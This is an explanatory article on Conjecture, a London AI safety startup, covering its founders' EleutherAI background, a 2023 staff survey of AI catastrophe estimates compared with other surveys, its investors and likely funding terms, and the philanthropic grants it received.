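# Conjecture: how investors funded an AI safety company that expected catastrophe

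## Conjecture, its founders and their estimates of catastrophe

Conjecture was a London company that researched how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, started work with a team of four in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. In a staff survey a year later, most of those who answered put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or permanently strip people of control over their future, above 60%. Technology investors provided most of the money for the company's efforts to prevent this. Leahy was chief executive until 2026, when he announced that the project was ending and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work).

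Conjecture worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people instructing them. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn to pursue something nobody asked for. The fear is that people could not correct such a system if it were capable enough. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions of AGI vary, which affects forecasts of when it will arrive.

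Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for equity, an ownership share that may carry votes as well as a claim on the company's value. Most of these companies stay small or fail, so the investors count on a few growing very large. Philanthropic funders are foundations, funds and individual donors that give grants and expect no financial return. In AI safety, many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and labour do the most good and send them there.

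A catastrophe estimate is the probability someone gives that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control. It is a personal judgement, since there is no series of past cases to calculate it from. Nobody can score the estimator's accuracy as they could a weather forecaster's.

### EleutherAI and the three founders

The founders came together through EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Leahy, Black and a third founding member, Leo Gao, gathered volunteers there to build an open version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept under its own control. At the end of that year, the volunteers released the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. They released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J in June 2021. GPT-J had six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was then the largest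 open model of its type. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was trained on hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave.

In 2019, while a student, the German-American programmer Leahy built a set-up in his dormitory room to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI was holding back the full version at the time, and Leahy delayed releasing his own model after people raised safety concerns with him. By 2021 he had a day job at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and ran EleutherAI alongside it. Black led the technical work on EleutherAI's largest models. According to the biography in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, Alfour developed a programming language straight after university and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy, then grew increasingly worried about catastrophic risk after trying GPT-3, studied AI and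 met Leahy in the EleutherAI community. His firm Marigold worked on the core software of the cryptocurrency Tezos and had more than 30 staff, so he had the most experience of running a company among the three.

Leahy feared AI, yet he and others at EleutherAI spent the better part of two years giving away language models, a choice he has consistently defended. *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), posted the day after the company's launch by Adam Shimi, one of its first staff, invited questions from readers, and Leahy explained his reasoning there. He wrote that the danger comes from the knowledge that large language models are possible and that they improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. He argued that OpenAI had already given that knowledge away by publishing its results, and that releasing the models themselves would help outside researchers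 study how they work while shortening the time to AGI only a little. In an interview three months later he allowed that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was. His argument depends on how much rivals would have learned without EleutherAI, which nobody can observe directly.

Unlike EleutherAI, Conjecture kept its models and findings private unless a review cleared them for publication, because, as Leahy explained, an open volunteer community can do little to hold back a dangerous idea once a member has had it. He also wanted to get away from the way EleutherAI's volunteers worked. They contributed in their free time, liked the interesting parts and left the bugs unfixed. The idea of a company dated from EleutherAI's early days and became concrete in September or October 2021. The two organizations stayed legally separate, but Leahy and Black still helped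 moderate EleutherAI and choose its projects.

Conjecture grew from the original four to at least 22 employees by 2023, most of whom joined during 2022. Leahy said that a single forum post was the only advertising for the first hiring round, and that about one application in three was really good. He added in July 2022 that he already wanted to hire more people than he had money to pay. The two people who wrote the company's best-received piece of theory left in late 2022, and several of its specialists in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) left after the company changed its research direction.

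Accounts of Conjecture's founding date differ by a few months, depending on whether they use the start of work, early 2022 or the announcement.

- **July 2021:** Leahy, still at Aleph Alpha, discussed AGI risk on a podcast.
- **Late 2021:** A team of four began work on what became Conjecture.
- **8 April 2022:** Leahy announced the company and named its investors.
- **November 2022:** Conjecture turned from interpretability towards cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems that reason in bounded, human-like steps that people can follow.
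- **Early 2023:** The company released Verbalize, a transcription product.
- **March 2023:** Leahy signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- **April and May 2023:** Conjecture surveyed its staff about AI catastrophe and published the answers on 22 May.
- **November 2023:** Leahy took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted.
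- **November 2024:** On a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), he discussed *The Compendium*, a long document on AGI risk.
- **2 December 2024:** Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software.
- **March 2026:** Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

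### What the founders said, and when they said it

Investors could react to a founder's catastrophe estimate only if they heard it before they invested. Public statements of alarm came well before the first investment, but they gave no numerical estimate.

Two of Leahy's interviews come from the EleutherAI years. In Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default*, recorded while the group was still working on GPT-Neo, he said that AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence. One heading in the episode is "AI risk is obvious once you understand it". On 16 July 2021 he gave a long interview to The Jim Rutt Show. The topics listed for that episode, *Currents 038* (2021), include AGI risk, safeguards, "risk thresholds & timelines" and whether AI would surpass human ability quickly or slowly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, the host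 introduced alignment as one of Leahy's greatest interests. So anyone who looked Leahy up in late 2021 could have learned that he thought AGI dangerous and took the danger personally. Neither he nor Alfour seems to have given a published percentage for the risk of catastrophe before the first investment.

Leahy (2022) announced the company in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. He wrote that it would "default to short timelines", meaning its staff planned on AGI arriving soon. He also wrote that the first AGI would probably come out of current machine-learning methods, but he gave no probability of disaster. The company's website at the time called it an AGI company dedicated to making AGI safe. When a reader in the thread that adamShimi had opened asked how a new AGI company would avoid speeding up a race, Leahy replied that the website copy was overzealous and would change.

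In the same thread, another reader asked what would keep Conjecture honest if it became the first to build an AGI that was both aligned and interpretable. Leahy answered that for anybody at all to be in that position would be a tremendous win, "a top .1% scenario". This ranks one exceptionally good outcome and does not imply a 99.9% chance of doom. Many outcomes could fall short of it without being catastrophes, and Leahy gave no probabilities for them in this answer.

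Leahy made his plainest early statement after Conjecture had raised money, in an interview dated 22 July 2022 in LessWrong's index *Conjecture (org)*. Discussing an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks humanity will very likely fail to solve alignment, he said, "I expect to die. I expect this not to work out." On an ordinary reading, that puts his estimate of the chance of catastrophe above one half. He thought researchers would certainly solve alignment given a hundred years, but doubted they could do it in five, with almost no one working on the problem and no way to run a full test that was safe to fail. The only percentage in that part of the conversation, 30%, was the chance of AGI within about five years that he considered large enough to act on.

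After that there is more on the public record, though more signatures and warnings than figures. In May 2023 Leahy signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, so his signature does not by itself show that his estimate was unusually high. In a hedged, second-hand report from around the same time, a forum reader recalled that Leahy was at "something like 90% doom".

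Alfour's views are less well documented. He argued about alignment with Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the field, in a Slack conversation on 11 December 2022, which Conjecture published in February 2024. Both dates fall after the first investment, and no percentage estimate of his own appears to be public from before or after it. Investors may have heard blunter statements in private in 2021 and 2022, but there is no dated figure to confirm it.

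### The staff survey of April 2023

The first known figures for the company as a whole came a year after its launch. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reported answers from 23 people across the company's teams, close to the entire headcount. Perhaps a third of the team worked on products, so the respondents were not all safety researchers.

Sala asked two questions about catastrophe. In the first, respondents had to say how likely "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" was to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covered the same outcome from AI systems in general, including "people intentionally using AI systems in harmful ways".

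The median estimate for loss of control was 70% and the mean was 59%. For AI catastrophe of any kind, the median was 80% and the mean was 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question, and most people gave more than 60% on both. The largest group of answers was between 60% and 80% for loss of control and above 80% for any catastrophe, with three people above 90% on the latter. Both means are well below the medians because a minority of employees gave much lower estimates.

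One respondent rejected the premise, and two more skipped one question each; Sala counted 22 answers to both questions. The write-up also wrongly treats one employee's answers as a probable misreading because the second probability was higher than the first. The second question includes everything in the first, so a higher answer to it is expected, and a lower one would be inconsistent.

The biggest weakness Sala acknowledged was that neither question had a time limit. Someone might put the risk at 40% this century and 70% over a thousand years, and the results would not show which period their answer covered. Several respondents complained about this, and Sala guessed that people had roughly the present century in mind. The estimates also took into account any good that safety work by Conjecture and others might do, so they should be higher if that work is left out.

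The survey's other weakness is that the respondents were Conjecture's own staff. One reader replied online that Leahy had founded the company because he expected disaster soon, and that organisations attract people who agree with their leaders, so the results would look about the same whether or not the danger was real. The reader added that similar numbers from staff at Facebook's AI laboratory would count for much more. This seems right, but although the survey is poor evidence about AI, it is good evidence about Conjecture, which is what matters for judging how investors treated the company.

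A third question asked when AGI would arrive, using the definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Eighteen people answered, and their best guesses ran from 2027 to 2035, with clusters at 2030 and 2035. Metaculus users expected 2031 at the time, and Sala thought that seeing this forecast had probably pulled respondents towards it. The upper ends of their ranges ran from 2029 to 2300, so some respondents were far less sure than the clusters suggest.

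### How far the staff stood from other people

In late 2023, for the first of two larger surveys, researchers from Berkeley and Oxford questioned 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed work on AI. Gizmodo reported the result under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. For the second, in February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for leaders in work on existential risk, polled attendees beforehand. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public.

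| Who answered | When | What the figure covers | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture staff (22 answers) | April 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control of AI | None | 70% | 59% |
| Conjecture staff (22 answers) | April 2023 | The same outcome through AI of any kind, including misuse | None | 80% | 71% |
| AI researchers (2,778) | Late 2023 | AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, in Gizmodo's paraphrase | None mentioned | About 5% | Not reported |
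| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The figures measure slightly different things. The 2026 question covered only the period up to 2100, which should lower answers compared with an open-ended question. It also did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking of nuclear war, which should raise them. Some attendees did not count a future without human rule as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. The exact wording of the question put to the researchers is less clear. A caption in the Gizmodo article mentions at least a 10% chance of "humans" being "unable to control AI systems", which is close to the phrase Sala used, and Sala had modelled the staff questions on earlier public surveys. This resemblance suggests that the comparison is fairer than the one-line paraphrase makes it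 seem.

Differences in wording can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 5% and 70%. Selection must be part of the explanation. The researchers qualified by publishing papers, and about 68% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, though around half of these optimists still allowed some chance of extinction. The summit's guests had made careers out of existential risk. Conjecture's employees had gone further and joined a company built on the premise that little time remained. The median estimate rises from each group to the next, as one would expect if people with higher estimates tend to take such jobs.

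Different timelines explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers thought that AI might do a surgeon's job, or an AI researcher's, by 2063, which leaves decades to solve alignment. Leahy argues that the danger comes largely from having so few years. But timelines cannot explain why Conjecture's staff were gloomier than the safety leaders. The leaders, surveyed in 2026, gave a median date of 2033 for AGI. Conjecture's staff, surveyed in 2023, favoured two dates, the earlier of which was 2030, so both dates were seven years away. The 2026 definition of AGI was stricter in some respects, since it required AI able to take over more than 90% of all jobs, including manual ones. Among the leaders, shorter timelines were only weakly associated with higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. The difference more likely came from Conjecture's view of how hard alignment is.

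Nine of the 59 in the 2026 group, or 15%, also put the risk at 70% or above, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The choice of guests may have lowered that share. One reader of the results guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk, and another pointed out that the event drew mostly from a different camp than supporters of a pause in AI development.

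## Who invested, on what terms, and why the founders chose investors

*We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* named seven individuals, "among others", as the company's backers. It called their money "VC backing" but named no venture firm.

Most of them had built or run technology companies. Nat Friedman had been chief executive of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and by 2023 he also sponsored EleutherAI. Daniel Gross, an investor, had co-founded a start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. The brothers Patrick and John Collison founded the payments company Stripe. Andrej Karpathy had been an early researcher at OpenAI and was running Tesla's AI work at the time. Arthur Breitman co-founded Tezos, a cryptocurrency whose core software Alfour's firm Marigold helped to develop, so he probably knew Alfour's work at first hand. Sam Bankman-Fried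 ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his foundation gave grants for AI safety.

The pressure on a company depends partly on whether its investors are individuals or firms. A venture firm mostly invests other people's money, which it has to return with a profit, usually within about ten years. Angel investors put their own money into young companies. They don't have to return it to anyone else, so they can back a project because they find it interesting or important. Conjecture did not say whether its backers invested their own money or funds they managed.

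At least one investor, Ian Hogarth, was missing from the announced list. He co-founded the venture firm Plural, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*, and became chair of the British government's new taskforce on AI safety in June 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he had to give up investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work, including Conjecture. He sold his Conjecture shares, along with those in Anthropic and the AI security company Lakera. The department had the sale price calculated as of June 2023 so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, but it did not publish the price of the Conjecture shares.

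Plural also has a page on Conjecture, which lists Hogarth as the investor but doesn't specify whether Plural itself held shares. In *Why we invested in Conjecture*, Hogarth gave a commercial reason: people prefer safer models, so alignment would probably become a key feature of advanced AI. Neither page gives a date for the investment.

### How much money came in

Conjecture has not published how much it raised in total. In a long review of the company from June 2023, two anonymous critics put the sum at roughly $10 million for 2022 and said that most of it was commercial investment. That fits Leahy's remark that the founders had wanted a sum of about eight digits to get started. Two company directories, Rocketlist and CyberDB, list $25 million without giving a source. Directories often copy from one another, so their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right.

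British companies must file accounts and report new shares to a public register. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register data, gives the company's incorporation date as 9 March 2022, thirty days before the announcement. It lists one shareholder, identifies Leahy as the only person with significant control, and names no investors. Endole's list of documents from April 2023 to October 2025 includes no notice of new shares.

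Conjecture Ltd's accounts show that it had £2.86 million in cash at the end of 2024, £4.8 million less than a year before, so it must have held about £7.7 million at the end of 2023. By then it had 25 employees and had been paying staff for nearly two years. An investment of $10 million in 2022 was worth only around £8 million. If that had been its only funding, the company would have spent just a few hundred thousand pounds by the end of 2023, and it could hardly have spent so little. More money must have come in by then, whether from investors, lenders, grants or customers. The critics' figure covered 2022, and they thought Conjecture might have raised more afterwards.

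Endole also reports that the company's total liabilities fell by £20.76 million in 2024, to £376,000. On paper, it therefore owed about £21.1 million at the end of 2023, when it had assets of about £8.9 million. That debt was roughly $27 million at the exchange rate of the time, close to the directories' $25 million.

All of this would make sense if investors bought shares in a parent company, which lent the money to the London company and later wrote off the loan. The London company would then have a single shareholder, a large debt and no new shares to report. Investors could instead have paid for a right to receive shares later, which accountants often record as a debt until the shares are issued. Both explanations are guesses, because Endole gives no cause for the fall. If either is right, reasonable estimates of what Conjecture raised are $10 million in the first year and $25 million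 in total by the end of 2023. The number of shares each backer received, the price and the dates remain unknown.

### What an investor gets that a grantmaker does not

A grant and an investment of the same size leave a company with different obligations. A grantmaker pays for work the applicant has described, usually gets reports in return, and may restrict how the recipient spends the money. If the work disappoints, the grantmaker can decline to give more.

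An investor buys new shares in the company at a price that implies a value for the whole company. The investor gets the money back only if the company pays dividends or somebody buys the shares, usually in a takeover, a later funding round or a stock-market listing. So an investor can wait years for a profit as long as the company is becoming more valuable.

The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer repeats an often-cited but rough figure that 75% of venture-backed start-ups fail, which means the successes have to be large. If an investor puts equal sums into four companies and three return nothing, the fourth has to return four times its cost for the investor to break even. If it returns ten times its cost, the investor gets back two and a half times the total outlay.

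The 2023 critics understood that the founders held most of the votes at Conjecture and that investors owned around a third of the company. Nobody has published the actual terms, so the following figures only illustrate how successful Conjecture had to be. If investors paid $10 million for one third of the company, they valued the whole at $30 million, including their $10 million. To get ten times their money, or $100 million, they would have to sell their third when the company was worth $300 million.

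In practice, they would need more than that because of dilution. Each later funding round creates new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If Conjecture sold 20% of the enlarged company in each of two more rounds, each round would cut the first investors' stake by a fifth. Their third would fall to about 21%, and the company would have to be worth about $470 million.

| Illustrative assumption | Implied value at investment | Investors' share when they sell | Company value for a tenfold return |
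|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for a third, no later rounds | $30 million | 33% | $300 million |
| $10 million for a third, then two rounds of 20% each | $30 million | 21% | About $470 million |
| $25 million for a third, no later rounds | $75 million | 33% | $750 million |

A tenfold return over ten years is about 26% a year. Research grants don't set targets like that. A company could reach it without making a profit if buyers of its shares expected large profits later, but a company that only published good alignment research would have given them little reason to expect any. The example probably overstates the share price slightly, since some of the critics' $10 million may not have been investment.

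Investors also negotiate rights beyond owning shares. A legal article published by both Mondaq and the National Law Review (2024) describes the usual American terms. Venture investors typically end up with about 25% of the company, somewhat less than the reported third at Conjecture. The company needs their consent to sell itself, pay dividends or take on debt. If it later sells shares at a lower price, anti-dilution terms adjust the early investors' percentage in their favour. Founders who want to sell their own shares must first offer them to the company and then to the investors. A "drag-along" clause requires the founders to vote for a sale of the company once the board and the investors have approved it. Investors may also have the right to make the company file for a stock-market listing.

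A grantmaker has none of these powers. Conjecture has not published its agreements, so its investors may have had all of them or hardly any. Leahy found the investors relaxed.

### Why Leahy preferred investors to grants

Leahy explained the decision in the thread that adamShimi opened after the launch. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why Conjecture needed products at all. Perez thought effective altruist donors, including FTX, had plenty of money and did not require a product. He added that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race between AI companies.

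Leahy replied that the hurdles and strings attached to philanthropic funding were "far greater than the laissez-faire silicon valley VC we encountered", though some of the founders had expected the reverse. He also thought philanthropic funding would be harder to scale. He said existing funds were great at making small and medium-sized grants, but were not generally interested in giving eight-digit sums to unproven teams with slightly unusual research directions. He acknowledged that this seemed to be changing. Perez's best example, FTX's Future Fund grant programme, had not existed when the founders were starting out.

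Leahy's fear of AI affected the choice too. He wrote that the founders might well have chosen differently if they had expected AGI later and if investors had attached more conditions. Someone who thinks there are only a few years left will give up a lot for speed, and may worry less about what investors will want in year eight. He considered investors the best route for anyone who wanted to "scale to a billion dollars as fast as possible with the most founder control". He wanted Conjecture to be able, in five years, to take a billion dollars and reliably turn it into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a different approach to alignment.

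Leahy's preference for investors depended on what else was on offer. He wrote that if FTX and Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, were to contract Conjecture for alignment work at $200 million a year, "this would of course change our strategy". That annual sum is about twenty times what the critics think the company received in 2022, so the remark doesn't show whether he would have accepted a realistic grant. But it does show that he regarded products as a way to pay for research. When a donor in the same thread offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI safety and asked whether Conjecture was looking for donations, Leahy suggested that they talk privately.

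Conjecture needed so much partly because it wanted to train its own large models. Perez asked how it differed from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also worked on alignment. Leahy said he believed Redwood used models that others had trained and made public. Conjecture wanted full control over its models so that it could train them at different sizes and study how alignment techniques worked as the models grew. He also thought that some properties worth studying might appear only in models close to the state of the art, most of which were private, and that such models would help with products. Perez also asked why the founders had not joined a laboratory that already had the computers. Leahy answered that their research plans were too different, and that newcomers could not join a laboratory and ask for a team to pursue them.

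He answered Perez's worry about resources by saying that a largely separate group could build the products, as software that customers rent over the internet, on top of models that Conjecture would be training anyway. He expected this to bring in much more money than the company would otherwise have had. He answered the worry about a race by saying that existing AI was already so capable that there was "unlimited potential for products" without pushing it further. Conjecture would only have to keep up, and he saw room for many companies to do the same without competing.

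This answer is weaker than Leahy's answer about money. To keep up with a fast-moving field, a company must buy more and more computing power, which gets more expensive as the leaders pull ahead. If the opportunities were as plentiful as he thought, other companies would also pursue them, perhaps with better models. Conjecture later had more difficulty with products than he had expected.

Another reader, Evan R. Murphy, asked how long the investors would wait for a profit. Leahy replied that they were looking for progress more than profitability, and that it would make no sense for them to have Conjecture settle on one main product while AI was changing so quickly. The company planned to spend its first few months on infrastructure and models and then try several prototypes. The investors' patience was in their own interest, since early shareholders do well if later investors pay a higher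 price, and signs of progress can be enough to persuade them to do so. It could not last indefinitely, because later investors would want evidence of their own.

### How much control the founders kept

Ofer, the reader whose question about a race had led Leahy to promise new website copy, asked how Conjecture would prove to other AI companies that it was not competing with them. Leahy said he had no concrete way to do this and asked for suggestions. Ofer also asked whether most people in AI safety approved of the company. Leahy said the founders had discussed the idea for nearly a year with alignment researchers, effective altruists and funders. By his account, many of the first reactions were quite positive, but people had raised concerns about the for-profit status, the research directions and the founders' record at EleutherAI. He considered approval only a useful signal, because a company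 that did only what everyone already favoured would add nothing new.

His main safeguard against investors was that the founders would stay in charge. Below the launch announcement, he wrote that they held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and that they had told investors they never wanted to give up either, even if the company went public. The board then had one seat, which he held. If it expanded, he would have three votes, enough to outvote two other directors.

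Founders can keep votes while they sell ownership by issuing two kinds of share. Shobe and Shobe (2025) define these dual-class structures as ones in which insiders' voting rights exceed their economic rights. It is unclear whether Conjecture needed such a structure, because Leahy did not say how large the supermajority was. Under British company law, shareholders need 75% of the votes cast to change a company's articles, its basic rules. If the investors' third carried ordinary votes in a British company, they could together have blocked any such change but not forced one through. If their shares carried fewer votes or none, the founders could have changed the rules without them, subject to whatever the contracts required.

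One reader asked whether shareholders could sue Conjecture if it acted against their financial interests. The reply discussed votes and board seats but not lawsuits. In the question-and-answer thread, Leahy pledged to remain in control of Conjecture and shape its goals. Ofer asked whether he really meant that as a pledge, whether another founder could also make it if the majority depended on more than one founder, and whether Leahy could hand full control to someone of his choice. The thread has no answer to these practical questions. Black resigned as a director in December 2023, according to Endole, and the company filed new articles the following month.

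Formal control also has limits, and a substantial number of founders have had to step down as chief executives while they still held enough votes, on paper, to stay. AVC's *Founder Control* (2019), written by a venture investor, advises founders who want to keep control to run the company well and have plenty of cash, so that they never run short with only their existing investors to turn to. A founder in that position may hold every vote and still have to accept the investors' conditions for the next payment.

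Conjecture's finances show how this limit could take effect. Its cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024, and at that rate the £2.86 million left at the end of the year would have lasted about seven months. The company kept operating until 2026, so it must have spent less, earned more or found new money.

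## What philanthropic funders gave and declined to give

Although Leahy preferred investors, Conjecture also asked philanthropic funders for money. Its critics say it fell back on venture capital partly because most of those funders turned it down. Publicly recorded grants total about $1.15 million, all for training programmes that Conjecture hosted rather than for its own research.

Most of this account comes from anonymous critics who reviewed Conjecture in June 2023 and from the company's leadership, who disagreed with them and sent a reply. The funders have published little beyond the amounts and purposes of their grants.

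### The approach to funders in 2022

In the thread that adamShimi opened in April 2022, Leahy said he hoped to work with Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruism fund. He complained about the hurdles but did not say whether the founders had formally applied to either. The concerns he had heard before the launch included "organizational alignment", which presumably meant whether the company would keep to its purpose. He did not say which concerns came from funders and which from researchers.

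A few weeks before Conjecture's launch, Bankman-Fried's foundation had opened a richer funder, the Future Fund. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, so the fund gave budgets to independent, part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, and let them choose the projects. It had invited 21 people to start with, and a typical budget was $250,000 to a few million dollars, to be spent in about six months. In its first public update, the fund said its main aim for 2022 was to test new ways of giving money away, mostly through regrantors and an open call for applications. This approach suited an unproven team that wanted a large sum.

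According to the critics, Conjecture's team spent a month of 2022 in the San Francisco Bay Area, when many alignment researchers were visiting, and tried to raise money from effective altruist funders while there. Three or four staff regularly worked at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in the field, and about 11, probably around half the company, worked there on the busiest day. Conjecture also held a party after an effective altruism conference for a couple of hundred guests, mostly alignment researchers.

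According to Conjecture's leadership, the company discussed its plans and shared documents with about 15 regrantors and the Future Fund team in a confidential Slack channel in August 2022. The leadership called these conversations "a deeper audit than pretty much any other" organisation in AI safety had gone through, and offered to publish them if the other participants agreed. The critics encouraged Conjecture to publish its past plans, but no transcript seems to have appeared.

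The critics did not dispute that the channel existed, but they denied that most of their review came from it, saying that over 90% rested on public information and their own impressions. They also removed two details that they thought Conjecture might have had in mind, one about its original research priorities and one about how fast it planned to grow. This suggests that the regrantors had heard about both.

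Nobody has said how much Conjecture asked for that August. If it still wanted about eight digits, regrantors alone would have had trouble providing it. Fifteen regrantors with the smallest typical budget together had $3.75 million, so reaching $10 million would have required several with larger budgets to commit much of their money to one company. The first group's six months were also nearly over. The Future Fund's own team could have funded Conjecture directly, but there is no public sign that it offered to.

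### The round that fell short

The critics also wrote that Conjecture tried to raise a Series B, usually a later and larger funding round, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could "become an alignment research organization". By their account, the round largely failed and the company turned back to venture capital. They added that Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough for its expansion plans.

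Conjecture's reply did not mention the round. Its leadership had refused to answer the review point by point, so the omission is not evidence for or against the claim. The critics did not give a date or target for the round, or say who declined. The August discussions may have been part of the same effort, since the Future Fund made investments as well as grants. If so, Conjecture made one long attempt to raise money in 2022 rather than two.

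If the critics are right, the usual order of events is wrong. Leahy chose investors over grants at the start, but within about a year the company wanted backers who cared about alignment and would let it concentrate on research. It returned to commercial investors after too few such backers came forward. This fits his remark in April 2022 that a large enough contract for alignment work would change the company's strategy. The people it approached would still have been buying shares, so some may have declined because of the price or terms rather than the research.

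### Grants for hosted programmes

Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, publishes its grants in a database, and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of its money, keeps a parallel record. Together they list four grants to Conjecture.

The largest grant helped to run the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which gives people entering the field talks, workshops and a research mentor. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022), it paid for office space and operations support so that scholars who had started in Berkeley could continue in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) describes a second grant for the London stage of the programme's third cohort. Open Philanthropy also supported the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine-learning skills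 to people interested in AI safety. According to Good Ventures' records, the fourth grant paid for a four-week course on the security of advanced AI systems.

| Award date | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $457,380 | London extension of MATS: office space and operations |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | London extension of the third MATS cohort |
| May 2023 | $223,569 | ARENA |
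| After May 2023 | $223,134 | AI security course for 20 people |
| **Total** | **$1,149,083** | |

The ARENA entry refers to earlier support in February 2023, but the second MATS grant has an award date of April. They are probably the same grant, though Open Philanthropy may have made another that is missing from the table.

The critics described Conjecture as a fiscal sponsor of MATS and ARENA, meaning an organisation that receives and manages money for somebody else's project. The grants fit that description. Open Philanthropy had been supporting MATS since April 2022, six months before it first paid Conjecture for the programme, and it split its support for ARENA between Conjecture and AI Safety Support. It seems to have chosen each programme first and then paid an organisation that could host it.

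Conjecture may have gained from hosting the programmes, which brought possible recruits to London. Part of the money could also have covered rent and staff time that Conjecture would otherwise have paid for itself. But the security course cost about $11,000 per participant, which leaves little after a month of teaching. The whole $1.15 million would have covered only about ten weeks of the fall in Conjecture's cash during 2024, even if the company could have spent it freely.

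Other grants may exist. The critics wrote that Conjecture had mostly failed to raise money from prominent effective altruist funders, and that when it succeeded it got much less than it first requested. They might have meant the training grants, but a smaller award for the company's own work would fit their description better. Neither they nor Leahy mentioned a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

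The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, was another possible source of money. It has a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for an £18 million award, but later cancelled that part of the programme. The document does not name the teams, so it is unclear whether Conjecture was one of them. The award was for a nonprofit, so Conjecture would have had to set one up to receive it.

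### Bankman-Fried's two roles and the collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried had already invested in Conjecture when the company explained its plans to the Future Fund team, which gave away his money. A grant from the fund would have helped a company in which he had a financial interest. Nobody has said whether the fund had a rule for such cases.

His investments and his philanthropy were not clearly separate. His trading firm, Alameda Research, held stakes in many companies, and the *Financial Times* published a leaked list of them in December 2022. Some entries are labelled "foundation", including $6 million of shares in Alvea, a vaccine start-up. The Block's *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (2022) counted 473 investments worth about $5.3 billion in total.

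Conjecture's place in this collection is unclear. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) went through the 16 European companies on the list, which included another British alignment company, Aligned AI, that received $146,000 in January 2022, but not Conjecture. Bankman-Fried may have bought his stake in Conjecture personally or through another company. If Conjecture had a parent company outside Europe, the stake might also have been listed under another region. The list may also have been wrong, since O'Brien warned that she could not vouch for its accuracy or completeness.

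FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 affected money already paid differently from money that Conjecture still hoped for. When an investor buys new shares and then goes bankrupt, the company normally keeps the cash, and the shares pass to whoever is collecting assets for the creditors. O'Brien reported that the Estonian company 3Commas told its customers after the collapse that Alameda had paid cash for shares and could not withdraw it. In Fortune's *FTX's venture investments in limbo with SBF in custody* (2022), one founder said he had seen no sign he would have to return his investment from FTX Ventures. Another company, LayerZero, said it had bought back its stake just before the bankruptcy. Creditors can often recover gifts more easily, because the recipient gave nothing of value in exchange. In this respect, Conjecture was probably safer with an investment from Bankman-Fried than it would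 have been with a grant.

The collapse also ended the Future Fund, and with it any money Conjecture still hoped to get from the people in the August channel. There is no evidence that any of them had promised it a grant, and they had had about three months to make one, so the bankruptcy may only have ended a request that was already failing. The bankruptcy also left the remaining funders of AI safety with more applicants, some of whom had been counting on FTX. The critics did not mention it when they explained why the Series B fell short.

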